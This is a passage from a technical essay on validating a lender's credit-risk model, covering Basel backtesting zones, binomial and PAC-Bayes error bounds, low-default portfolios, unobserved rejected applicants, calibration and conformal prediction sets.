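| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The bank multiplies its model-based capital requirement by a factor that depends on the zone. The factor is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone and reaches 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. A bank that would hold $150 million in the green zone must hold $170 million after five breaches and $200 million after ten.

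The steps are sized to correct the model's loss estimate. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the reported 99% loss covers only 98% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, the true 99% loss is about 1.13 times the 98% loss, which matches the step from 1.50 to 1.70. The same calculation for ten breaches gives 1.33, which matches the step from 1.50 to 2.00. Extreme trading losses are more common than a normal distribution implies, so the correction may still be too small. The Committee says it took this into account.

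The error rates are tolerable because the penalty is graded. If five breaches meant losing permission to use the model, a bank with an accurate model would lose that permission about once every nine years. Instead, the bank holds somewhat more capital and can try to show the supervisor that the breaches were bad luck. It has to document and explain every breach anyway.

The test catches models that understate losses but not ones that exaggerate them, although a bank whose model exaggerates losses has to hold more capital. Even after a clean result, such as four breaches in 250 days, the 95% upper limit on the true breach rate is about 3.6%, so the bank can't rule out that its model's coverage is below 97%.

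The calculation also assumes that the days are independent. A model that reacts slowly when markets become volatile can be right on average over several years and still have its breaches in clusters. The 2011 US guidance therefore told banks to check both the number of breaches and whether they cluster.

More data would make the test more accurate. Over 1,000 days, a cut-off of 18 breaches would keep both the chance of rejecting a correct model and the chance of accepting a 97% model below 2%. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and a bank may have changed its model and its portfolio several times by then.

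For individual trading desks, the Committee did use a hard cut-off. A desk that in 12 months has more than 12 breaches at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, has to calculate its capital with the supervisors' standard formula. A correct model will practically never exceed 12 breaches, but many bad models also pass. A model with 95% coverage, which has five times as many breaches as it should, stays within the 12-breach limit 51.8% of the time.

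Desks also face a test of whether the risk model leaves out something important. The bank compares the daily profits and losses that the risk model implies with those it gets by fully revaluing the same positions. A desk is in the green zone if the rank correlation between the two series is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. A correlation below 0.70 or a gap above 0.12 puts the desk in the red zone, where the bank must use the standard formula. The Committee gives p-values for the gap thresholds (0.264 at 0.09 and 0.055 at 0.12) but no error rates for the correlation thresholds, so the chance that they put a desk in the wrong zone is unknown.

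The breach count doesn't require a theory of how markets move. Supervisors need only the daily estimates and results, so they can apply it to a simple formula or a neural network. The Basel backtest is strong evidence that supervisors can set a passing standard without a theorem.

### Why loans are harder to test

The lender's model would be much harder to judge this way. A value-at-risk estimate can be checked by the next evening, so a year produces 250 forecasts with known outcomes. The lender needs 12 months to check one forecast, so checking 250 consecutive forecasts would take 250 years. The 2011 US guidance acknowledged this difficulty but still expected banks to backtest such models, and also to watch early-warning measures starting soon after launch. The lender could count missed first payments, though a borrower who misses one may still repay the loan.

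The lender has 60,000 outcomes, far more than 250, which would help a great deal if the loans were independent. The expected number of defaults is 2,400, and with independent loans the standard deviation would be 48. A supervisor willing to accept a 5% false-alarm rate could then set the limit at about 2,479 defaults, or 4.1% of the loans, and a model that was even slightly too optimistic would fail.

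But all 60,000 borrowers went through the same year in the same economy. If the defaults of any two of them have a correlation of only 0.001, the standard deviation of the total number of defaults grows from 48 to about 375, and the 60,000 loans provide as much information about the average default rate as 984 independent ones. To keep the false-alarm rate at roughly 5%, the supervisor would have to raise the threshold to about 3,017 defaults, or 5.0%. A model that predicts 4% when the true long-run rate is 5% would then pass about half the time.

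The result also depends heavily on the assumed correlation, which the lender can't estimate from a single year. The lender would need records covering at least one recession, and probably several. Trading days share shocks too, but a year of them still provides many separate tests of the model.

Supervisors would also have to decide what to measure. A value-at-risk model estimates the same thing at every bank, the amount that losses will exceed on 1% of days, but AUC depends on the borrowers as well as the model. A lender that accepts only very safe borrowers will usually get a lower AUC than one that accepts a wide mix, even with an equally good model, because its borrowers are harder to tell apart. A national minimum of 75 would therefore penalize some lenders for their choice of customers.

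Calibration would be a better candidate, because if a model gives a group of loans a 4% chance of default, 4% of them should default, whichever lender made them. Calibration couldn't be the only test, because a model that gives every applicant the average risk would pass. The 2011 guidance treated accuracy as relevant for models that forecast values and discriminatory power as relevant for models that rank risks, and the lender's model does both.

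The lender has no market price from which to work out whether the 40,000 applicants it rejected would have repaid. Trading desks don't have this problem, because market prices let a bank calculate what yesterday's positions would have earned even if it sold them this morning. The Basel rules use that calculation.

The lender can still use zones for the loans it does observe. Its committee could agree before launch that a default rate above 4.5% requires a written explanation from the developers, and that a rate above 5% also triggers a cap on loan size until the validator has reviewed the model. It should record the chance of a false alarm at each threshold and the correlation it assumed, because a committee that sees 4.6% in the first year will want to know how easily chance could explain it.

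## Bounding a model's error from test data

Before the lender's committee can agree on thresholds, it needs to know how much a test on past loans can establish. Suppose the validator runs the boosted model on loans that the developers never used. The model puts 1,000 of them in a low-risk band, and ten of those defaulted. The observed default rate is 1%, but the committee cares about the band's true rate, because it plans to approve such applicants with few further checks.

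### Two formulas for the limit

The simpler formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

> true rate ≤ observed rate + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of loans tested. For n = 1,000 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the square root is 0.039, so the limit is about 4.9%. That is nearly five times the observed rate. The formula is so cautious because its margin depends only on n and δ, and would be just as wide if half the loans had defaulted. Rare events vary much less from sample to sample. At a true rate of 1%, the number of defaults among 1,000 loans has a standard deviation of about 3, compared with 16 at a rate of 50%.

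The exact binomial limit, also known as the Clopper–Pearson limit, takes this into account. For k defaults among n loans, it is the largest p for which

> Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ δ.

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer defaults if the true rate is p. If the band's true rate were 2%, the chance of ten or fewer defaults would be about 1%, so the validator can rule out 2%. The limit is about 1.7%, the rate at which this chance reaches 5%. No valid test-set bound that uses only the number of defaults can be tighter.

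Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, also describe a compromise called the Chernoff bound. It is the largest p for which kl(q, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, where q is the observed rate and

> kl(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The 95% limits for an observed default rate of 1% are:

| Loans tested | Defaults | Exact | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
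|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 13.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.2% |

With Hoeffding's formula, the lender would need about 31,000 loans to get the limit that the exact formula gives with 1,000. The choice of formula can also change a decision about the whole model. If the model gets 350 of 10,000 held-out loans wrong, the exact limit on its error rate is 3.8% and Hoeffding's is 4.7%. Predicting "no default" for every loan is wrong 4% of the time, so only the exact limit shows that the model does better.

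The exact formula works only for outcomes that are either right or wrong. The other two also cover quantities that vary between 0 and 1, such as the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Hoeffding's formula is mainly useful for planning, because it is easy to solve for n. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 15,000 loans, whatever the error rate.

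Small samples give loose bounds whatever formula is used. A band of 100 loans with one default has an exact upper limit of 4.7%, which is above the average default rate for the lender's approved loans. The validator therefore can't show that this band is safer than average, even though its observed rate is a quarter of the average. The error for a small protected group is hard to bound tightly for the same reason.

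### Portfolios with few defaults

Banks faced this problem long before they used machine learning. Loans to governments, other banks and very safe companies may go years without a default, but estimating their risk as zero would be absurd. In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) proposed using the exact upper limit as the estimate.

Their example has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, with A the safest. In one year, no borrowers in A default, two in B do, and one in C does. With only 100 borrowers and no defaults, grade A's own data give a 95% upper limit of 3.0% on its probability of default. But if A is no riskier than B, and B no riskier than C, the worst case for A is that all three grades are equally risky. The bank can then count all 800 borrowers as evidence about A. With three defaults among 800, the limit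 for A falls to 0.97%. The limit for B is 1.10%, based on the 700 borrowers in B and C, and the limit for C is 1.57%.

This method assumes that the grades are ranked correctly. A bank with a long-established rating system may be comfortable with that assumption, but the lender's validator should be more careful. Pooling the new model's bands to get a tighter limit assumes that the model ranks applicants correctly, which is one of the things under review.

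All of these limits also assume that borrowers default independently. Pluto and Tasche dropped that assumption by using a model in which borrower i defaults when

> √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · ξᵢ

falls below a threshold. S is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, ξᵢ is the borrower's own luck, and ρ is called the asset correlation. Borrowers are then independent only once the state of the economy is given, a distinction that Grigutis (2023), in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, sets out in more detail. With ρ at 12%, the lowest value in the Basel formula for corporate loans, the limit for grade A jumps from 0.97% to 3.42%.

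The same calculation raises the limit for the lender's low-risk band from 1.7% to about 5.9%, because the ten defaults could reflect a good year. Consumer loans may be less correlated than corporate ones, but even at ρ = 4% the limit would be about 3.0%. If the committee wants a limit on the band's long-run default rate, the correlation assumption matters more than the choice between the exact and Chernoff formulas.

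More years of data lower the limit a lot. If none of the 800 borrowers defaults in one year, the 95% limit on the yearly default rate is 0.37% with independence and 1.31% with correlation. If none defaults in five years, the limit is 0.07% with independence and 0.16% with correlation that fades quickly from one year to the next, as Pluto and Tasche assume. Correlation therefore multiplies the limit by about 3.5 with one year of data and by about two with five.

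They did not say which confidence level a bank should use. In the correlated example with three defaults, the limit for grade A is 0.71% at 50% confidence and 10.08% at 99.9%, so the choice of level can affect the limit more than the data do. They favoured moderate levels because they wanted to estimate average risk for calculating capital. A committee that wants a limit it can rely on has more reason to choose 95%, and it should choose before seeing the results.

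### What invalidates the limit

The formulas require that nobody used the test loans to choose the model. Suppose the developers build 20 versions, test them all on the same 1,000 loans and submit the one with the fewest defaults in its low-risk band. Each version's limit has up to a 5% chance of being false. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one limit is false could be as high as 64%, and the version with the luckiest result is especially likely to have a false limit.

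The validator can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of versions. With 20 versions, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the exact limit for ten defaults among 1,000 loans rises from 1.7% to 2.2%. Ten design choices with three options each would allow 59,049 models, and correcting for all of them would raise the limit to only about 3.4%.

The correction for testing several versions of a model on the same data works only if the validator knows how many versions to count. If the developers look at each result before designing the next version, the count has to include every version they would have built had the results been different, and nobody records those. It is usually easier for the validator to withhold a set of loans from the developers and use it only once.

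Leakage from the future is harder to correct. Suppose one input is the number of times the lender has phoned the borrower, which the lender's database updates throughout the loan. Borrowers who miss payments get more calls, so the model looks excellent on held-out loans. The limit on the model's error is valid for loans with this field filled in, but a new applicant hasn't had any of those calls. A larger test set would only make the validator more confident in the wrong number. No formula can detect this problem, so the validator has to check when the lender recorded each input.

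A milder form of leakage occurs when the developers split loans at random. Two loans to the same borrower can end up on opposite sides of the split, as can loans from the same month, which share the same economic conditions. Testing on loans made after the training period avoids some of this leakage and is closer to how the lender will use the model.

When a lender buys a model, its validator may not know whether the vendor trained it on the test loans. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) shows that an evaluator in this position who sees only the model's outputs on the test set can still measure its performance if, and only if, the data come close to consisting of a small number of distinct cases. Loan applications with dozens of numerical fields rarely repeat, so the lender should test bought models on loans that the vendor could not have had.

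### Bounds without a test set

The correction for choosing among models also explains how learning theory can do without test data. Suppose the developers list every model that their method could produce before they look at any loans. If there are K models on the list, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

> true error ≤ training error + √( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

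The developers can now train on all the data and still have a limit on the model's error, but the limit is loose when K is large. If describing the lender's 300 trees takes 70,000 bits, or about 230 bits per tree, the list has K = 2⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries, and the margin is 64 percentage points even with all 60,000 loans used for training. To reduce the margin to one point, the developers would need a model they can describe in 13 bits, roughly enough for a single split in a single tree.

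VC theory, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, extends this idea to infinitely many models. It counts the ways in which the models can label a set of examples, and summarises this in the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that they can label in every possible way. Large neural networks can label huge numbers of examples in every possible way, so the resulting bounds are often "vacuous", meaning that they allow an error rate of 100% or more. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, calculated another classical type of bound, based on the size of a network's weights, for a network that recognises handwritten digits. The bound allowed an error rate of about 300 million percent, while the network's actual test error was 0.5%.

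PAC-Bayes theory reduces the penalty by treating models unequally. Before seeing the data, the developers spread probability over the possible models in a distribution P, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution, Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

> kl(training error of Q, true error of Q) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n,

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved the probabilities. If the developers guessed well in advance which models would turn out to be good, the penalty is small. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this approach to get meaningful limits for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. But those limits apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q. Later work often had a similar restriction. *Non-vacuous Generalization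 Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a limit for the language model LLaMA 2 that covers a version compressed to two bits per weight, and may not hold for the original. A bank needs a limit for the model it will actually run.

Bazinet and colleagues limit a model's error by training a second, simpler model that has a good limit of its own, then counting how often the two disagree on new examples, which don't need known outcomes. The original model's error is at most the simpler model's error plus the rate of disagreement, and both have upper limits. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on error was 1.79% for the digit network and 17.36% for a larger network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, whose test error was 5.84%. That is a big improvement, but both results come from the variant in which the simpler model gets its limit from a test set. The best variants that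 relied on training-set theory gave limits of 3.45% and 28.13%.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, calculated limits on the error of language models that judge whether other AI systems' outputs are safe. They kept an existing judge fixed and trained only a tiny adjustment to it. In one case the adjustment took 80 bits to describe, so the penalty was small even though the judge has eight billion parameters. With 792 examples and a smaller judge, they obtained a limit of 39% on an error rate that was about 20% in testing. With about 300,000 examples, the limit was 23% and the test error 21%. Adjustments made the usual way take at least 800,000 bits to describe, and their limits were vacuous every time.

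*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for language models trained from scratch. The bounds get stronger as the models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion. They cover how well a model predicts text, which is weak evidence of whether it answers a bank's questions correctly.

Theory for tree-based models has also improved, though less usefully for the lender. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (2020) proves a bound that depends on the margin, which is how clearly the trees' combined vote favours one answer. The bound can be much tighter than earlier margin bounds and is never worse than a leading one, but it leaves out constant factors, so the validator can't turn it into a percentage. In *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018), Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin called the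 existing guarantees unsatisfying for random forests, whose trees are trained without regard to one another's mistakes. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data, so they could use the examples left out of its resample as test data. One of their approaches bounds the forest's error at twice that of an average tree. If an average tree were wrong on 4.5% of loans, the bound could be no lower than 9%, however much voting reduced the forest's actual error.

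A bank with plenty of data has little reason to avoid a test set. Holding out 10,000 of its 60,000 loans would reduce the model's accuracy, though probably not by much, and would give a limit within about 0.3 percentage points of the observed error. Lamb and colleagues found that their method gave a tighter bound than a test set, by up to 27 percentage points, when they held out only a small share of the data. The test-set bound became tighter once they held out around 10% of the examples on their two smallest datasets, and only 1% on a dataset of about 29,000.

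PAC-Bayes should be most useful when data are very scarce, because each example held out for testing then makes the model noticeably worse. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial problems with 30 to 60 examples, optimising both the bounds and the learning methods for those problems. The PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound but looser than the exact binomial limit. This supports the view that the theorems described as missing in the 2021 complaint would add little to what a validator can already compute for a finished credit model.

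### Testing a model and testing a method

Banks sometimes replace a model soon after finishing it. Suppose the lender wants to retrain its model every month on the latest loans and asks the committee to approve the retraining procedure once, rather than each new version. The committee would then need a bound on how well the training method performs in general.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, proved that such a limit is usually out of reach. They consider tests that can run a training method as often as they like, on any data, but make no assumptions about how the method works or where the data come from. Such a test should certify that the method's average error is below some level τ, and should wrongly certify a bad method with probability at most α. With N examples in total and a method that trains on n of them at a time, the chance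 of certifying a method whose true average error is R is at most about

> α · (1 + (τ − R) / (R_max − τ))^(N/n),

where R_max is the worst error rate that any model could have on the data.

Suppose the lender trains on 50,000 loans, has 60,000 in total, and wants to certify that its method's average error is below 5%. The method's true average error is 3.5%, and the worst possible model would be wrong on about 96% of loans. At α = 5%, the chance of certifying the method is at most 5.1%. Certifying at random 5% of the time, without using the data, would work almost as well. To have an 80% chance of certifying the method, the lender would need at least 170 times as many loans as it trains on, or about 8.5 million.

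One training run provides only one example of what the method produces. Luo and Barber show this with a simple test that splits the data into separate batches, trains a model on each and checks it on a single new example. Although the test checks each model only once, in many cases it comes close to the best possible performance. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest, reuses the same examples and can't overcome this limit on performance. It may still give a good estimate, but the estimate has no guarantee without further assumptions.

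The lender could assume that the method is stable, meaning that removing one loan from the training data hardly changes the predictions, but this helps only if the method is extremely stable. With 50,000 training loans and an error of 0 or 1 for each prediction, the impossibility result still holds if removing one loan may change the average error on a new loan by 0.00004. Below roughly that level, every training run produces a model with nearly the same error, so testing one model is as good as testing the method. The lender can easily compare the two models it has built, but it can't prove without assumptions that boosting beats logistic regression in general, because comparing two methods is just as hard as testing one.

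The result covers the worst case over all methods and all data. Boosting may avoid the worst case on loan data, and a validator who has watched 20 retrained versions perform similarly has some reason to trust the next one, but no proven limit on its error. If the committee wants a guarantee, it should approve a finished version and a test that every later version must pass before the lender uses it. If there are twelve versions a year, the validator can divide δ by twelve so that all twelve limits hold together with 95% confidence.

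Such a test is slow because outcomes take twelve months to arrive, so it can't include the newest loans. The disagreement bound of Bazinet and colleagues partly solves this by bounding the gap between two models' error rates without any outcomes. Suppose the retrained model and the approved one classify 150 of 10,000 recent applications differently. With 95% confidence, they disagree on at most 1.7% of all such applications, so the new model's error rate is at most 1.7 percentage points higher than the approved model's. The lender can calculate this on the day it retrains, and can include applicants it rejected. However, 1.7 points is a large potential increase for a model with an error rate near 4%, and the bound doesn't cover calibration. It works best as a quick check that a routine update hasn't changed the model much.

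### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

Every limit so far that depends on defaults covers only people who got a loan. The lender approved 60% of its applicants, and 4% of those defaulted. If q is the default rate that the rejected 40% would have had, the rate for all applicants is

> 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × q.

Without any assumption about q, this lies between 2.4%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and 42.4%, if none would have. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range, which would be the same with six million approved loans instead of 60,000.

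An assumption about the rejected applicants narrows the range. The lender presumably had some skill at choosing borrowers, so the rejected applicants would probably have defaulted at least as often as the approved ones. If they would have defaulted between one and five times as often, the overall rate is between 4.0% and 10.4%. The factor of five is a judgement, and the validator should record it next to the result so that a committee member who thinks a factor of ten is possible can recalculate the upper end, which becomes 18.4%.

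Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, applied a more refined version of this reasoning to 372,346 personal loan applications that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia received between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third ended in a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The other applicants include people the bank turned down and people who declined its offer, perhaps because another lender offered better terms.

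The study assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, those without a loan would default at least as often as those with one, and at most Γ times as often. At Γ = 1, the bank's records contain everything relevant to the comparison, and a credit score built for the study has an AUC of 63.7. At Γ = 1.5, its AUC could be anywhere from 57.5 to 70.5.

That range is 13 points wide, while the hypothetical lender's committee was weighing a four-point gain from switching to the boosted model. The gain may be less uncertain than either model's AUC, because the same outcomes are missing for both models. But the models' predictions differ most for applicants near or below the cut-off, for whom the lender has few or no outcomes.

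The assumption also affects who gets credit. Rambachan and colleagues built a second score that allows for applicants without a loan being up to twice as risky as similar applicants with one. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to the second score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications, or about 37,600 people.

They also suggest working backwards to find the value of Γ at which a conclusion no longer holds. In their data, the ordinary score's mean squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for the others. This gap could vanish only if applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar ones with a loan. A validator may find it easier to judge whether 1.69 is plausible than to pick a value of Γ with nothing to base it on.

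Lenders can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. Credit records may show whether a rejected applicant later defaulted on another lender's loan. If applications go to loan officers at random and some officers are more lenient, the outcomes of the extra loans they approve provide evidence about the people whom stricter officers reject. The same framework can include both kinds of evidence as limits on how different the unseen outcomes can be.

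The most direct evidence would come from lending to some rejected applicants chosen at random. If 60 of 500 such loans default, a rate of 12%, the exact 95% upper limit for the rejected group is about 14.7%. The upper end for all applicants then falls from 42.4% to about 8.3%, without assuming how much riskier the rejected applicants are. The lender would lose money on many of those 60 loans, and would have to decide whether it is fair to lend to people it expects to struggle. It could reduce the harm by keeping the loans small, although people may repay small loans more reliably than the larger ones they applied for.

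## Stating the uncertainty of a single decision

Suppose the validator has shown that the lender's model is wrong on at most 3.8% of loans like those in the test set. A loan officer deciding one application can't tell from this whether the model is right about that applicant. The model may almost never be wrong about people with no debts and a steady salary, but do little better than guessing for people who recently became self-employed. The 3.8% limit applies to the loans as a whole and may not hold within each group.

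### Calibration

The officer could look at the predicted probability instead, but that number is informative only if the model is calibrated. Formally, a model f is perfectly calibrated if

> P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every probability p that it produces, where X is the applicant's record and Y = 1 means default.

Predicting 4% for every approved borrower would satisfy this definition, so the validator still has to test how well the model ranks them.

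To measure calibration, validators usually sort held-out loans into K bins by predicted risk and compare predictions with outcomes in each bin:

> binned error = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · | default rate in bin k − average prediction in bin k |.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that adding √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) to this figure gives an upper limit on the true binned error with confidence 1 − δ. For 10,000 loans and 95% confidence, this margin is 2.4 percentage points. That is large compared with an average default rate of 4% because the margin, like the one from Hoeffding's formula, ignores how rare defaults are. For a single bin, the validator can get a tighter limit on the default rate from the exact binomial formula.

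Bins can also hide errors. Suppose the model predicts a 3.9% risk of default for half the borrowers and 4.1% for the other half, but 8% of the first half default and none of the second half do. A bin that holds both groups has an average prediction of 4% and a default rate of 4%, so the binned error is zero even though every borrower's predicted risk is off by 4.1 percentage points.

Narrower bins would reveal the problem in this example, but no choice of bins solves it in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if a model's outputs vary continuously, no assumption-free method can certify that its unbinned calibration error is small. For predictions near 4%, a valid 95% upper limit on this error would nearly always be about 7.7 percentage points or more, however many loans the validator tested. A boosted model has a finite number of possible outputs, but 300 trees can produce so many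 that the validator is hardly better off.

If a model is badly calibrated, the developers can correct its outputs using loans they didn't train it on. Binning groups similar predictions and replaces each one with the default rate in its group. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it never reverses the order of two predictions. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with only two parameters, so it needs the least data.

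Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) that Platt scaling can't guarantee calibration without assumptions, even with unlimited data, whereas binning can. The expected calibration error after binning is at most √(K/2n), which is 2.2 percentage points for K = 10 bins and n = 10,000 loans. At a default rate of 4% and with 1,000 loans in each bin, it would be closer to 0.6 points. However, binning gives everyone in a bin the same probability, so the lender can no longer rank them. Platt scaling keeps the ranking and may work well on the lender's data, but the validator would have only test results as evidence of that, not a proof.

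Another method, the Venn–Abers predictor, gives a range for each applicant's probability of default. It fits the isotonic regression twice, once as if the new applicant had repaid and once as if the applicant had defaulted, and reports both results. A narrow range, such as 2.8% to 3.1%, would mean that one more outcome barely changes the estimate, while a wide range, such as 2% to 9%, would mean that the lender has seen few similar predictions before.

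### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction attaches a set of possible outcomes to each prediction and controls how often the set contains the true one. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for the lender:

1. Train the model, and set aside 999 other loans with known outcomes for calibration.
2. Score each of these loans as one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With a predicted risk of 3%, a loan that was repaid scores 0.03 and one that defaulted scores 0.97.
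3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off. For n = 999 and 90% coverage (α = 0.1), this is the 900th smallest.
4. For a new applicant, compute the score for "repay" and for "default", and keep each outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new loan is exchangeable with the calibration loans, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This guarantee holds for any model, though a terrible model's sets will often be too large to be useful. It doesn't extend to applicants whom the lender used to reject, or to a changed economy.

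The 90% is an average over both calibration samples and applicants. Across samples of 999 independent loans, the lender's actual coverage follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution if no scores are tied. Its standard deviation is about 0.95 percentage points, and nearly half of all samples give coverage slightly below 90%. A committee that wants to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90% can use roughly the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th. The spread will be wider if borrowers' outcomes are correlated.

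Rare defaults cause a more serious problem. Predicting "repay" for everyone covers 96% of the lender's loans, which exceeds the 90% target but covers no defaulters. Split conformal prediction also meets the target while covering almost no defaulters. About 959 of the 999 calibration loans were repaid, so the 900th smallest score will normally belong to a repaid loan. If that score is 0.11, "default" enters an applicant's set only when the predicted risk is at least 89%, which a credit model hardly ever predicts. An applicant with a predicted risk of 5% gets the set {repay}, and one with a risk of 15% gets an empty set.

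The usual repair is to compute a separate cut-off for each outcome, which gives class-conditional coverage: the sets contain the truth for 90% of those who repay and for 90% of those who default. In the calibration sample, the cut-off for "repay" is the 864th smallest of the 959 scores from repaid loans, and the cut-off for "default" is the 37th smallest of the 40 from defaulted ones. If these correspond to predicted risks of 9% and 2%, the results are:

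| Predicted risk | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | {repay} |
| 2% to 9% | {repay, default} |
| Above 9% | {default} |

This has two drawbacks for the lender. First, much of its business probably falls in the middle band, where the set includes both outcomes. Second, the cut-off for "default" depends on only 40 people, so the coverage of defaulters has a standard deviation of 4.6 points and could easily be 83%. Reducing the standard deviation to one point would take about 1,000 defaulters, or 25,000 calibration loans. The lender has only 2,400 defaulters in all and needs most of them for training. At 99% coverage, 40 defaulters wouldn't be enough to set any cut-off, and every set would have to include "default".

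The set {default} is also easy to misread. The method may leave "repay" out of the set for 10% of borrowers who repay, which is 5,760 of the 57,600 in the lender's portfolio. If it does, at least 70% of the people with the set {default} would repay their loans, even if all 2,400 borrowers who default also got that set. A lender that automatically refused everyone with that set would therefore mostly refuse people who would have repaid.

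### Why no method can cover every individual

A 90% guarantee for each class is still an average over the people in it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%. A patient would reasonably want the 95% to hold for people with exactly their own age, history and symptoms.

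Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual applicant unless its sets are useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove this theorem for yes-or-no outcomes, and it applies when applicants' characteristics vary continuously. A method with this guarantee must include each possible outcome in each applicant's set at least 90% of the time, so at least 80% of the lender's sets would contain both "repay" and "default". The lender could do as well by ignoring the data and giving 90% of applicants both outcomes and the other 10% an empty set.

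The proof adds an imaginary type of applicant, one in a billion, who has a particular record and always defaults. A sample of 999 loans has about a one-in-a-million chance of including such a person, so the lender's data almost always look the same whether or not the type exists. A method with guaranteed 90% coverage for everyone must therefore include "default" among its predicted outcomes for that record about 90% of the time, even if the type doesn't exist. The same argument works for any record and for a type that always repays.

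One compromise is to promise coverage only for groups above a certain size. If the promise applies to every possible group that makes up at least 10% of applicants, Barber and colleagues show that a method can do essentially no better than raise its average coverage from 95% to 99.5%, which makes the sets much larger. This is because, when nearly every applicant has a unique record, someone can always define a group that consists mainly of applicants whose sets are wrong. If only 0.5% of all sets are wrong, they can make up at most 5% of any group that contains at least a tenth of the applicants.

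Coverage is much easier to guarantee for groups that the lender fixes in advance. The lender can split the calibration loans into, say, first-time borrowers, existing customers and the self-employed, and compute a cut-off for each. Coverage then holds within each group, although with 100 calibration loans in a group it has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The lender can also compute a separate cut-off for each outcome within each group, but it will soon have too few defaulters. Class-conditional coverage of 90% needs at least nine defaulters in a group, and 100 self-employed borrowers with an average default rate would include about four. Every self-employed applicant's set would then contain "default", whatever the model predicted.

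If a group is too small to have its own cut-off, the validator can still measure the group's coverage on held-out loans and report it with a binomial confidence limit. This would at least reveal a failure as bad as the one for the doctor's younger patients.

### Tests on financial data

The lender's trap is common in real data. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, compared conformal methods on 15 public datasets in which one outcome is less common than the other. They include 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, of whom 22% defaulted, 1,000 German loan applicants, and 284,807 European card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. The target was 90% coverage, and the averages over all datasets and seven types of model were:

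| Method | Coverage of the rarer outcome | Average set size | Cases without a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 30.5% | 1.04 | 12.5% |
| Class-conditional | 92.2% | 1.36 | 38.3% |

On the Taiwanese card data, class-conditional cut-offs raised the coverage of defaulters from 57.7% to 90.3%. The standard method would probably do worse at the lender, where the default rate is much lower, at 4%. It did poorly on two non-financial datasets with event rates closer to the lender's. Standard sets from boosted models covered 0.8% of component failures in a dataset where 1.7% of trucks had one, and standard sets covered 4.0% of hazardous rock bursts in a dataset where 6.6% of mining records preceded one.

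These coverage results are convincing because they agree with the theory and hold across all seven types of model. The paper's figures for cost savings are harder to trust. A threshold tuned to the costs of errors has an average cost of 0.340 in the results table but 0.510 in the text. The cost of a review can't explain the difference, because that method sends no cases to a reviewer. According to the text, isotonic regression also reduced the share of unclear cases for random forests, but in the table that share rises from 26.2% to 41.3%.

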